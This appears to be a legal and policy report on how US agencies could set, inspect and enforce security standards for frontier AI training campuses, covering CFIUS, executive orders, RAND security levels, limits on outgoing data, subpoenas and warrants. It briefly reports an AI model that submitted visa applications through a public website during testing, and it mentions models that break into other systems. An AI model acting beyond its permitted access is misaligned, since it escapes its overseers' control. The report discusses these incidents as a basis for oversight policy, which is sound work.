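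The Institute for Progress proposed a larger bargain in its *Compute in America* series. The government would create "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, ten times the power of the example site. It would help finance power plants and speed up permits, and AI companies would commit to stronger security in return. The zones could include federal land, retiring coal plants and places with existing nuclear power.

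The institute reasons that developers are in a race, so one that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that do not. If security also brought faster access to electricity, the same spending would help a company compete. This offer addresses the problem of cost well and avoids a fight over whether an agency can order security directly. But it is worth most to a company that still needs a site and power, and the example site already has both.

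The government also cannot attach whatever security terms it likes to an ordinary permit. If A needed a federal permit to fill a wetland, for example, the Army Corps of Engineers could require steps to limit the damage to the water, but it could not easily require C to encrypt its weights, because the permit law has a different purpose. A zone would work better as a separate agreement in which the government provides money or land and the company agrees to meet a security standard. The agreement should let the government recover the benefit if the company later ignores the standard, because a company that has built its campus no longer needs a fast permit.

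### Mitigation agreements with foreign investors

In the foreign investor variant, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that the Treasury chairs, may review the purchase of the stake in company A under 50 U.S.C. 4565. The process usually works like this:

1. The investor and A notify CFIUS, or CFIUS opens a review on its own.
2. CFIUS has 45 days to review the deal and can investigate for another 45.
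3. If the deal creates a national security risk, CFIUS can negotiate or impose terms to reduce it. The result is a mitigation agreement or order.
4. If no terms are adequate, CFIUS can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it.

CFIUS may not have power over every foreign stake. It can review any deal that gives a foreign person control of an American business. It can usually review an investment without control only if the business deals in critical technology, certain kinds of infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and the investor gains specified kinds of access or influence. A landlord with no access to its tenants' computers might not qualify, so a small, passive stake in A could escape review.

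If CFIUS has jurisdiction, a mitigation agreement could bar the investor's staff from the server halls, require A to appoint a government-approved security officer, and let the government reject suppliers of cameras and locks. An outside monitor could report on whether A complied.

The terms must address a risk that results from the deal. Keeping the investor's representatives away from C's servers clearly meets that test, but a barrier against domestic protesters would meet it only if the investment made an attack more likely. CFIUS also makes agreements with the parties to the deal, which would not normally include B and C. It could require A to seek promises from them, but A's existing contracts might not give it the right to demand those promises.

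These agreements can affect security inside a large American company. T-Mobile, which Germany's Deutsche Telekom controls, accepted one in 2018 when it planned to merge with Sprint. CFIUS later fined it $60 million for failing to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and failing to report some incidents promptly. The agreement let the government act on weak security without first showing that customers had been harmed.

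The current administration is less interested in long-term supervision. President Trump's February 2025 investment policy called for mitigation through concrete actions that companies can finish within a set time, rather than perpetual compliance duties. Installing separate access controls would fit that policy better than years of inspections.

The investor can avoid an agreement by abandoning the purchase before it closes. After closing, A and the investor cannot simply withdraw from the agreement, and a serious breach could lead CFIUS to reopen the deal. But if the investor sells its whole stake to an American buyer, CFIUS would normally have no reason to keep the terms. The site could then return to weaker protections even though C's weights would be as valuable as before.

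### The voluntary framework of June 2026

The administration has also sought cooperation from AI developers that receive no contract, land or investment approval. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which developers submit models to a classified test of hacking ability. A developer whose model exceeds the test's threshold would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. Earlier drafts proposed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

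The order's licensing clause is narrower than the explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing that the National Law Review describes. Officials cannot use the order as authority for a licensing requirement, but they keep any power that other laws give them. The clause also concerns the development and release of models, not the protection of buildings. It would not block a security standard for data centers if Congress authorized one.

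The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It cites the June export controls on Anthropic and GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released broadly only after officials approved. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with different politics, also describes the result as de facto licensing.

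This fairly describes the pressure on developers, but it does not show that the framework is legally binding. Officials completed the framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but in mid-October Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, was still asking which models it covered. Because the text is unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether it protects weights or training sites.

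If C left the framework, the June order would not let an agency force it back in. The main pressure on C to stay would be the threat of an export restriction like Anthropic's, and Commerce would need to find a legal basis for the restriction in export law.

### The September accord and the October statement

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. The controls should cover models that hack or enter other systems in unintended ways, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

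An outside auditor could find weaknesses, especially in the limits a developer places on its own models. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government auditor and no common method of testing. The accord's published commitments also include little about protecting a campus from theft or sabotage. If C signed a similar promise, A and B would still not have made one.

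Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. A signatory could withdraw without breaking a rule in the accord. If the company kept advertising an independent audit that had ended, the FTC might treat that as deceptive. A company that was open about withdrawing would risk only losing customers or the government's goodwill.

On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate AI strategy and recommend how to oversee the technology. On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website during testing. The department processed none of them, and a department official said the model had not compromised any of the department's systems.

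The next day the Force declared that AI companies had to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The Force presented this as a national security obligation. But it named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

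Clayton soon made the duty sound less settled. On October 17 he explained why the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The Force has 120 days to send the President its recommendations, so they are due in about February 2027. If the Force already had a clear legal power to require reports, it could have named the statute and the penalty in its October statement.

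The Force can coordinate agencies that do have legal powers, and a developer may report an incident to stay on good terms with them. C would probably do so if it hoped to win a Pentagon contract or avoid an export restriction. But under *Youngstown*, the President cannot create a duty for private companies merely by having a task force announce it. If C did not report an incident, the government would need another law to penalize it.

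## Writing a standard that an inspector can check

An agency with authority under a statute, a license condition or a contract still has to tell companies what to do. If it only told them to take appropriate measures, each company would decide what was appropriate, and an inspector could not show that it was wrong. The agency has to choose which facilities to cover, which companies must comply, how capable an attacker they must plan for, and whether to require specific measures or specific results.

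### Which facilities to cover

The threshold should include sites like the example campus and leave out ordinary data centers. An agency could use any of three measures:

| Threshold | Advantage | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | The utility already measures it, and an owner cannot easily hide it. | It covers large sites that only stream video, and misses a small site that stores a copy of the weights. |
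| Computing capacity | It leaves out sites with few AI chips. | Chips improve, so a fixed figure covers more and more ordinary sites over time. |
| Models trained at the site | It follows the thing a thief wants. | Only the tenant may know what it is training, and a new model can change a site's status overnight. |

A facility's measured computing capacity also depends on the numerical precision the agency uses. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the 2023 reporting order's threshold falls from roughly 100,000 of these chips to 50,000 if the agency counts 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI data centers are moving to lower-precision numbers to save time and power, so a rule would have to state which precision it means.

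A company could also stay under any threshold by dividing its machines among several sites. Microsoft already links distant data centers with dedicated fiber so they can train one model together. A rule should apply its threshold to the combined capacity of all sites that work on the same model.

A combination would probably work best. Power could be the first screen, perhaps at the 50 megawatts NERC has proposed for its own register of data centers. The owner of a site above that line would have to report whether the site contains AI chips, and the full security duties would begin once a tenant trained or stored a model that took more than a set amount of computation to train. Sites that hold only models whose weights the developer has published need little protection against theft, although an attacker could still sabotage them.

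### Who must comply

The agency could make one company responsible for the whole site, much as nuclear law does with the holder of a reactor license. Inspectors would know whom to call, and that company could not blame the others. At the example site the obvious choice is company B, but B would then be responsible for A's fence and C's passwords.

C may not want B to supervise it either, because B's technicians may be among the people C wants to keep away from its weights. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared facilities, where users want their data kept private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators have to guard against harmful code that tenants run.

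Giving each company duties for what it controls is more practical, but it leaves gaps where their responsibilities meet. For example, when A's plumber enters B's server hall to repair a cooling pipe, each company might assume the other is escorting him. The rule could require all three companies to sign a single site plan that assigns every task to one of them, and it could make B responsible for any task the plan leaves out.

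### Which attackers to plan for

The most widely used scale of attackers comes from RAND (2024), a research organization that interviewed more than 30 experts for its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and estimated which attackers could use each one. It then defined five security levels (SL), each of which includes everything in the levels below it:

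| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login checks beyond a password, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded buildings, visitor logs |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for any work with weights, approval by several people for sensitive actions |
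| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights while in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The case for requiring a high security level is that foreign intelligence services are the main reason for federal involvement, and RAND did not expect SL3 to stop them. But RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. A rule nobody could meet would amount to a ban on training, and a court would want very clear authority from Congress for such a ban.

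SL3 is a more realistic minimum. Anthropic says its security measures, which include two-person authorization and limits on outgoing data, protect against non-state attackers. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that a developer can take such measures and still do its work. The agency could add a few SL4 measures that take a long time to build. RAND similarly advises companies that must climb several levels quickly to start early on the measures that cannot be rushed.

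The experts agreed much less about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An agency that chose SL4 would need its own evidence to defend that choice, because companies could cite experts on either side.

RAND's levels also cover only the theft of weights, not sabotage, so a rule for the whole campus would need separate requirements for power, cooling and the integrity of training. RAND did not intend its lists as a compliance regime. One SL4 item is "significant investment in advanced security systems", which an inspector could not measure.

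### What others have built on the levels

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force, is the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into requirements. It assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

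The draft would require weights to stay in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only approved software. Each enclave must be inside a single facility. The buildings would follow some of the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms where they handle their most sensitive secrets, including entrances with two sets of doors to stop one person from following another inside.

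An agency could not adopt this draft as it stands, because each developer decides which of its models need SL5 protection and the company's own security chief certifies the building. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of self-certification as an open question, along with whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scale to the techniques that make models better. These techniques are harder to guard than weights because an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. An essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

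### What existing standards leave out

Companies already follow many general security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation examined several of the most common in February 2026, including NIST's catalog of security controls (SP 800-53), the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and SOC 2, which auditors use to assess service companies. It found that much of their content still applies to AI training, but that their authors had not designed them for it. The main gaps are:

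- **Assets.** The standards do not define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data.
- **Inspection points.** They assume that a device can examine traffic as it passes, but the fast networks that join AI chips have no place for one.
- **Incidents.** They offer no common terms for events such as stealing weights or tampering with a checkpoint.
- **Suppliers.** Only a few companies make the key hardware, so buyers have little power to demand better security from them.
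- **Leaking signals.** Electronic equipment gives off signals that a spy nearby can sometimes read, and standards for unclassified data centers rarely require enough protection against this.

The foundation recommends an overlay, a document that adapts an existing catalog to a particular setting. Many controls in SP 800-53 contain blanks. One requires an organization to prevent the unauthorized removal of data and to test its defenses at a frequency the organization chooses. An overlay for training facilities could set that frequency at every three months, and an inspector could then ask for the last four test results.

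NIST is developing overlays for AI systems and published a concept paper on them in August 2025. A separate draft profile from NIST (2025) applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The foundation wants to extend this approach to data centers.

### What NIST's draft recommends

NIST's July 2026 draft on AI data centers, SP 800-239, is closer to the subject but less specific. Guo and Tomlinson address mainly the organizations that design and run these facilities. They recommend that operators:

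- log the questions users put to a model and its answers, in order to detect attempts to copy the model by querying it
- verify every user, device and program continuously, even inside the network
- use chips that check their own startup software and keep data encrypted from the operator during processing
- require a person's approval before critical actions, such as putting a new model into service
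- build monitoring into the facility from the start, so that evidence of compliance is always available

The last recommendation would help inspectors most. Guo and Tomlinson point out that a traditional audit covers a single moment, while models and data at an AI facility change constantly. An inspector who visits once a year therefore also needs records from between visits.

Public comments on the draft closed on September 25, 2026, and no final version is known. Even a final version would be voluntary for private companies, although Wiley thinks it may later appear in government contracts, as SP 800-53 has (*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*). The draft would also make a poor regulation because most of its advice includes no figures. Guo and Tomlinson present it as groundwork for later guidelines.

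### Measures or results

A rule can require a specific measure, such as a particular kind of lock, or a result, such as keeping unauthorized people out. Measures are easy to check, but they become outdated quickly and may not suit every site, which is why TSA rewrote its pipeline directive to focus on results. Requiring results gives companies more freedom, but a vague requirement is hard to enforce. A court threw out the FTC's order that LabMD run a reasonable security program for that reason.

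RAND describes the same trade-off, in which a company can follow a flexible framework faithfully and remain insecure, while a company with a long checklist may neglect dangers that the list omits. The best requirements for an inspector specify measurable results. For example, an inspector can measure whether copying the weights out over the network would take at least nine days, but can't measure compliance with a general instruction to protect the weights from theft.

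### A limit on outgoing data

Suppose C's weights fill a one-terabyte file, which is 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy the file out in about 2.2 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, but would need about 9.3 days at 10 megabits a second.

The rule could read:

> The combined rate at which data can leave the systems that hold a covered model must be low enough that copying out the smallest usable version of its weights would take at least nine days.

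The word "combined" matters because ten connections limited to 10 megabits a second each would let the file out in about 22 hours. "Smallest usable version" matters because a thief inside the system might shrink the file to a quarter of its size by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, with some loss of quality. The smaller file would leave in 2.3 days at 10 megabits a second, so the limit would have to fall to about 2.6 megabits a second.

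The delay helps only if somebody notices the theft and can cut the connection. If B reviewed its traffic once a month, a nine-day theft could finish between reviews, so the rule should also require daily review. A thief could also copy the data at a tenth of the permitted rate and finish in about three months, so B would have to look for small, steady flows as well as large ones.

An inspector would ask for:

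- a diagram of every route out of the protected systems, including backup lines and remote maintenance links
- the settings of the devices that enforce the limit, and a list of the people who can change them
- daily totals of outgoing data for the past year, none above 108 gigabytes if the limit is 10 megabits a second
- the network provider's own traffic records, to compare with B's
- a live test with a harmless 10-gigabyte file, which should take about 2.2 hours to leave (if it takes 80 seconds, the connection is running at a gigabit)

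Normal work needs some exceptions to the limit. C has to move finished models to the sites that serve customers, and it could use encrypted drives after two people approve each transfer. Thiergart and colleagues require physical media for any transfer above the limit. They acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible, so an agency might instead allow fast encrypted links between facilities that all meet the standard. However, an intruder at one site could then reach the weights at another. Training data could still come in at full speed, since the limit applies only to data going out.

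Serving customers from the same machines is a harder problem. If C's answers to users came to a terabyte a day, a limit high enough to allow that traffic would also let someone copy the weights out in a day. C could run its public service elsewhere, or remove unneeded text from the answers before they leave the protected systems.

RAND found that experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an online essay, argues that they are fairly simple to enforce and could work even if an attacker fully controlled the servers behind them. Anthropic already uses preliminary limits of this kind. The objections are strongest for sites that serve the public, so a rule could start with sites used only for training.

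The limit would not stop a person from walking out with a copy, since a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The standard would also have to control storage devices at the doors.

### Dividing the duties at the example site

| Company | Duties | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| A (owner) | Fences, guards and entrances; searches for storage devices; protection of the power and cooling controls | Visitor and search records; whether a tester can get in without permission |
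| B (operator) | Limits on outgoing data; security of the management network; software updates; screening of its technicians | Device settings; traffic totals; the time taken to repair known flaws |
| C (tenant) | A list of all copies of the weights; encryption keys; approval of access; screening of its researchers; limits on what its models can reach | The access list, compared with current staff; records of two-person approvals; tests of the models' isolation |

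Some duties require the companies to exchange information. B cannot set the right limit without knowing how large C's weights are, and the limit has to fall if C brings in a smaller model that also needs protection. The rule could require C to tell B the size of a model's smallest usable copy before the model arrives, without requiring C to reveal how the model works.

The agency can impose the requirement in each row only on a company that its statute covers. A rule under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, for example, would probably have to leave out C's row.

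### Turning the draft into a binding rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, answers the significant ones and then publishes the final rule, which usually takes effect at least 30 days later. If the agency chose nine days for the data limit, it would have to explain why. It could not easily add a major requirement to the final rule that the public had no reason to expect from the proposal. The process can take years, as it has for CISA's incident reporting rule.

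An agency may skip the comment stage if it has good cause to find that comments would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Courts read this exception narrowly. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted rules issued without prior comment after the September 11 attacks for revoking the certificates of pilots whom TSA considered security threats. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the same court rejected a rushed rule that mainly helped one engine manufacturer with a problem it had created for itself.

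Protection against foreign spies is closer to the pilots' case, but experts have warned publicly about the theft of weights for years, so a court might ask why the agency had no time for comments. The agency would have a better argument just after discovering a specific intrusion. Even then, the agency would be safer imposing one or two urgent measures and taking comments on the rest.

The agency could save work by incorporating an outside standard by reference, which gives the standard the force of law without reprinting it. The Director of the Federal Register must approve the incorporation, and the public must have reasonable access to the text. The rule covers only the edition it names, so the agency has to amend the rule to adopt a later one. SP 800-53 with a new overlay would be the best candidate, because many companies already use the catalog and the agency could set the values it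 leaves open.

### Keeping security plans out of public records

The rule has to be public, but a site plan that shows every camera and network connection would help an attacker. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the act has no general exemption for sensitive security information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the act's exemption for internal personnel rules did not allow the Navy to withhold maps and data about explosives stored at a base in Washington State.

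The exemption for confidential business information would probably protect most site plans. The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that the exemption applies at least where a company keeps the information private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, so the agency should put that assurance in the rule. Secrecy laws for transportation and electricity cover only information about those systems. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects what companies submit voluntarily, so it may not cover a plan that a rule requires.

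The agency can also avoid collecting the plan. The public rule would state the nine-day requirement, and the plan, which includes device settings and cable routes, would stay at the campus. An inspector could read it there and take away only a record of the result, so the agency would hold fewer details that someone could request or steal.

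## Demanding information and entering the facility

A federal agency can ask any company how it protects its computers, but it needs a statute to make the company answer. It usually also needs a warrant to enter a site without the company's consent.

| Step | What the agency needs | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Nothing | No legal consequence |
| Compulsory report | A statute that allows it | The penalty in that statute |
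| Subpoena | A statute, and a demand that is relevant and not too broad | A court can order the company to comply |
| Inspection by consent | Permission from whoever controls the space | The inspector has to leave |
| Inspection under warrant | A statute and a court's approval | The company risks contempt of court |

### Requests and compulsory reports

Developer C can decline a request or answer only some of the questions, but knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime even if the answer was voluntary. Under the June 2026 executive order, the government can likewise request access to unreleased models but not require it. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would create the first federal duty to provide such access, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

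To compel a company to report, the government needs a statute such as section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which it used for its AI reporting program. The FTC can separately order a company to file a special report on its business, even if the agency does not suspect a violation.

The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more companies the same questions. Under its rules, the office presumes that a survey of a whole industry covers at least ten companies, so an agency could not skip approval just because only eight companies train frontier models. The government cannot penalize a company for ignoring a survey that lacks this approval.

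### Subpoenas

A report contains only what the company chooses to include. With a subpoena, an agency can demand the underlying documents or question employees under oath. Agencies issue these subpoenas without going to a judge first. The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about hotel records, cites a Justice Department count of about 335 such subpoena powers across the federal government.

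The usual test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop certain trade practices and later demanded reports on whether they had obeyed. The Court upheld the demand and set three conditions:

- The agency has authority to make the inquiry.
- The demand is not too indefinite.
- The information is reasonably relevant.

The agency can demand records without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, protects a company's records only against demands that are too vague or too broad. The Court let the Labor Department demand a newspaper publisher's records to find out whether the wage law covered the publisher. An agency with authority over large AI sites could likewise subpoena company B's records to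 learn whether its campus is large enough for the rule to apply. A corporation also cannot refuse such a demand by claiming a right not to incriminate itself.

If an agency has authority over C's security, it could very likely require C to hand over a list of everyone who can open the model weights, along with a year of access logs. A demand for every document C has ever written about security would probably be too broad. The agency would also struggle to justify demanding the weights themselves, because an inspector can check how C protects them without having a copy, and a copy in a government office could also be stolen.

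The Court in *Morton Salt* expected companies that found a demand excessive to ask the agency to narrow it before asking a judge to call it arbitrary.

If a company ignores a subpoena, the agency or the Justice Department asks a federal district court to order compliance, because the agency cannot punish the company directly. The company can raise its objections in court, and it is in contempt only if it disobeys the court's order. CISA's subpoenas for incident reports work the same way.

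### Inspections under section 705

A subpoena does not authorize inspectors to enter the facility. C's logs may show that two people approved every transfer, but an inspector has to visit to find out whether staff prop open the server room door.

Section 705 allows the President to inspect the "premises or property" of "any person" (U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*). That includes all three companies at the example site. An executive order delegates this power to the Department of Commerce, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

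The power has several limits:

- **Purpose.** The inspection must be necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the act. Checking the security terms of a rated order plainly qualifies. Inspecting a campus that has no rated order or federal loan would be harder to justify, although the government could argue that the visit was part of a study of industry's capacity to support national defense.
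- **Preparation.** An official must define the scope and purpose beforehand and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data.
- **Enforcement.** The clause on disobeyed subpoenas covers only testimony and documents. To get through a locked door, the government would have to rely on section 706, which lets a court order compliance with any part of the act.

Section 705 also depends on an act due to expire on December 11. A separate statute on the defense industry, 10 U.S.C. 4818 (*Data collection authority of President*), has almost the same inspection wording. But it serves only certain chapters of defense law, so it would be a weak basis for inspecting a site with no military work.

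### When the owner asks for a warrant

On September 11, 1975, a federal workplace safety inspector visited Barlow's, Inc., a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. The company had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. Bill Barlow, who ran the business, asked whether the inspector had a warrant, learned that he had none, and refused to let him into the work area. A court later ordered Barlow to admit the inspector, and Barlow refused again.

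In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the business by five votes to three. The workplace safety law allowed inspections without mentioning warrants, but the Court held that the Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes. An inspector may observe whatever the public can see, but ordinarily needs a warrant to go further without the owner's consent.

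The Court made these warrants fairly easy to get. A criminal search warrant requires probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. An administrative warrant, which is a court's permission for a regulatory inspection, requires one of two things:

- specific evidence of an existing violation
- a general inspection plan, based on neutral criteria, under which the agency selected this business

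The government told the Idaho court that its visit to Barlow's was part of an inspection program, but it did not describe the program or explain why it included Barlow's. An agency that inspects AI facilities should be ready to describe its program and explain how it selects sites. Because there are few frontier training facilities, the agency could inspect every site once a year, in random order, with extra visits after a serious incident. It would have difficulty showing that its plan was neutral if it visited only the one developer that had criticized the administration.

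A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the agency can still make a surprise visit. The company can also see from the warrant what the inspector may examine. But if Congress has not given an agency the power to inspect C's security, there is no inspection program for a judge to approve.

### Whether AI facilities are closely regulated

Some businesses cannot insist on a warrant because the government supervises them so closely that their owners cannot reasonably expect privacy. The Supreme Court has recognized four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

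*New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a junkyard, set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also make inspections regular and predictable enough to substitute for a warrant.

*Patel* narrowed the exception in 2015. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck the rule down 5–4, holding that an owner must have a chance to get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty. The Court also found that hotels were not closely regulated, because nothing about running one is inherently dangerous and most of the rules they follow apply to many businesses.

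The government has some arguments for treating AI facilities as closely regulated. The Court upheld New York's junkyard rules even though they were fairly recent, because junkyards that dismantle cars were a fairly new business, and AI facilities are newer still. In *Patel*, the Court also gave great weight to danger, and the government could point to models that have broken into other companies' computers. Lower courts have not confined the exception to the original four industries. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the Ninth Circuit upheld warrantless inspections of a massage business despite *Patel*.

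The companies have the better argument. The rationale for the exception is that an owner entered the business knowing that the government supervised it closely, but an AI developer today enters a business with no federal license and a voluntary testing framework. New York's junkyards also belonged to the secondhand trade, which the state had regulated for many years, while ordinary data centers have no comparable history. NERC's proposed rules would regulate how a campus draws power, which has little bearing on how privately C may keep its weights.

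Even if a court were convinced of the danger, *Burger*'s third condition would not be met unless a statute set out an inspection program for AI facilities that could substitute for a warrant. Congress could enact one, but a single inspection clause in a law that otherwise regulates lightly might not be enough. In *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, Little reads *Patel* as appearing to restrict the warrant exception generally.

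The practical loss for the government is modest. Surprise matters at a data center because logs and device settings are easy to alter, but an agency can still arrive unannounced by seeking a warrant without notifying the facility.

### Trade secrets

C might object that an inspection would expose its trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given research data to EPA so it could sell pesticides. The Court held that disclosing data Monsanto submitted while the law promised confidentiality could be a taking, but that Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because it had fair warning.

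The government replies that looking at a secret does not disclose it. An inspector who reads C's security settings on site and records only whether they pass leaves C's secrets as valuable as before. It is also a crime for a federal employee to disclose a trade secret without legal authority. Even if a taking occurred, the usual remedy would be compensation, not an order stopping the inspection.

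C's claim would be stronger if the government published the information or gave it to a competitor. Section 705 protects confidential answers, but the President may release them if he decides that withholding them would harm national defense. The government might argue that this clause gave C the same warning Monsanto had, but Monsanto chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell a pesticide, while C would be compelled to answer. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand property in return, and training a model on private land looks more like selling raisins than selling a pesticide.

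### Physical intrusion

Company A might argue that forcing it to admit an inspector takes its right to keep people off its land. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a California rule letting union organizers onto farms was a taking, even though the rule limited their access to three hours a day, 120 days a year.

The Court protected ordinary inspections. Owners never had a right to exclude officials making a lawful search, so a search that complies with the Fourth Amendment and state law takes no property from them. The government may also require access for reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit or license. The example site has no license that requires security inspections, so the government would have to rely on the rule for lawful searches, which should be enough for a visit under a warrant.

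Permanent arrangements are riskier. In 1982 the Court held that a New York law was a taking because it made landlords accept a cable company's equipment on their buildings. B could raise the same objection to a government-owned sensor in its server racks. The agency could reduce the risk by requiring B to buy and run its own sensor.

### Outside auditors

Few federal inspectors know how to check the internal network of an AI cluster, so an agency may want private auditors to do some of the work. The rule could require each company to hire an approved auditor and send the agency the results, or the agency could hire auditors itself.

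If the agency sends a contractor, the contractor is acting for the government, so the warrant rules still apply. The company may also object that the statute allows only officials to enter. Two federal appeals courts disagreed about this in 1981. The Ninth Circuit let EPA use contractors as "authorized representatives" under the Clean Air Act, and the Tenth Circuit did not. Unless the statute clearly allows contractors to enter, an agency should send an employee along and have the contractor advise.

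An auditor may gather facts and recommend a result, but the agency must make the final decision. The D.C. Circuit held in 2004 that an agency generally cannot hand its decisions to an outside body without authority from Congress. That limit would also matter if the government adopted an industry proposal, described by King & Spalding, for a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees stockbrokers.

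Suppose an auditor certifies B's limit on outgoing data but misses a backup line, and a thief uses that line to copy C's weights:

- **Company B** is still responsible for breaking the rule, unless the rule protects companies that relied in good faith on an audit.
- **The auditor** may owe B damages under their contract, which may cap the amount. C would find it harder to sue, because it did not hire the auditor. If the auditor knowingly lied to the agency, it could face prosecution.
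- **The government** would probably owe nothing. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some suits over federal employees' negligence, generally excludes independent contractors.

An auditor chosen and paid by B also has a reason to be lenient. The agency could assign auditors itself and recheck a sample of their work.

### An inspection at the example site

Suppose the Defense Production Act is still in force and B has accepted a rated order for an isolated 50-megawatt military cluster, with security terms. B has in turn ordered a stronger fence from A. An inspection might go like this:

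1. Commerce defines the purpose, which is to check the fence and the cluster against the order, and confirms that no other agency has the information.
2. The inspector arrives, shows her credentials and asks to come in. A's manager agrees. She examines the fence, the visitor records and the controls for power and cooling.
3. At the server hall, B's manager asks for a warrant. A has a key, but a landlord generally cannot consent to a search of space that its tenant controls, so the inspector does not use it.
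4. She finishes the parts of the visit that nobody has refused, asks B for its reasons and reports to her superiors. The workplace safety rule quoted in *Barlow's* tells inspectors to do the same.
5. The government asks a federal judge for a warrant covering the military cluster, the devices that control outgoing data and the related logs. If it fears that B will alter the logs, it can apply without telling B. It also subpoenas the network provider's traffic records, which B cannot change.
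6. The inspector returns with the warrant and checks the items it lists.

B has not broken the law by asking for a warrant. Section 705 makes willful refusal a crime, but under *Patel* the government could not punish B before giving it a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. Once a judge issues the warrant, B can ask the court to cancel it, but it risks contempt if it simply refuses entry.

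The warrant would not let the inspector search C's machines, which use the other 450 megawatts. If B's management network also controls those machines, she could check the parts of the network that affect the military cluster, but she could not open C's files to see whether C had encrypted its weights.

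## Enforcing the standard against an owner who refuses

An agency can order a company to comply and can propose a fine, but if the company keeps refusing, the agency usually has to go to court. Most available fines are small compared with the cost of a large AI campus. A judge's order is a more serious threat because the judge can keep increasing the penalties until the company complies.

### From first notice to criminal charge

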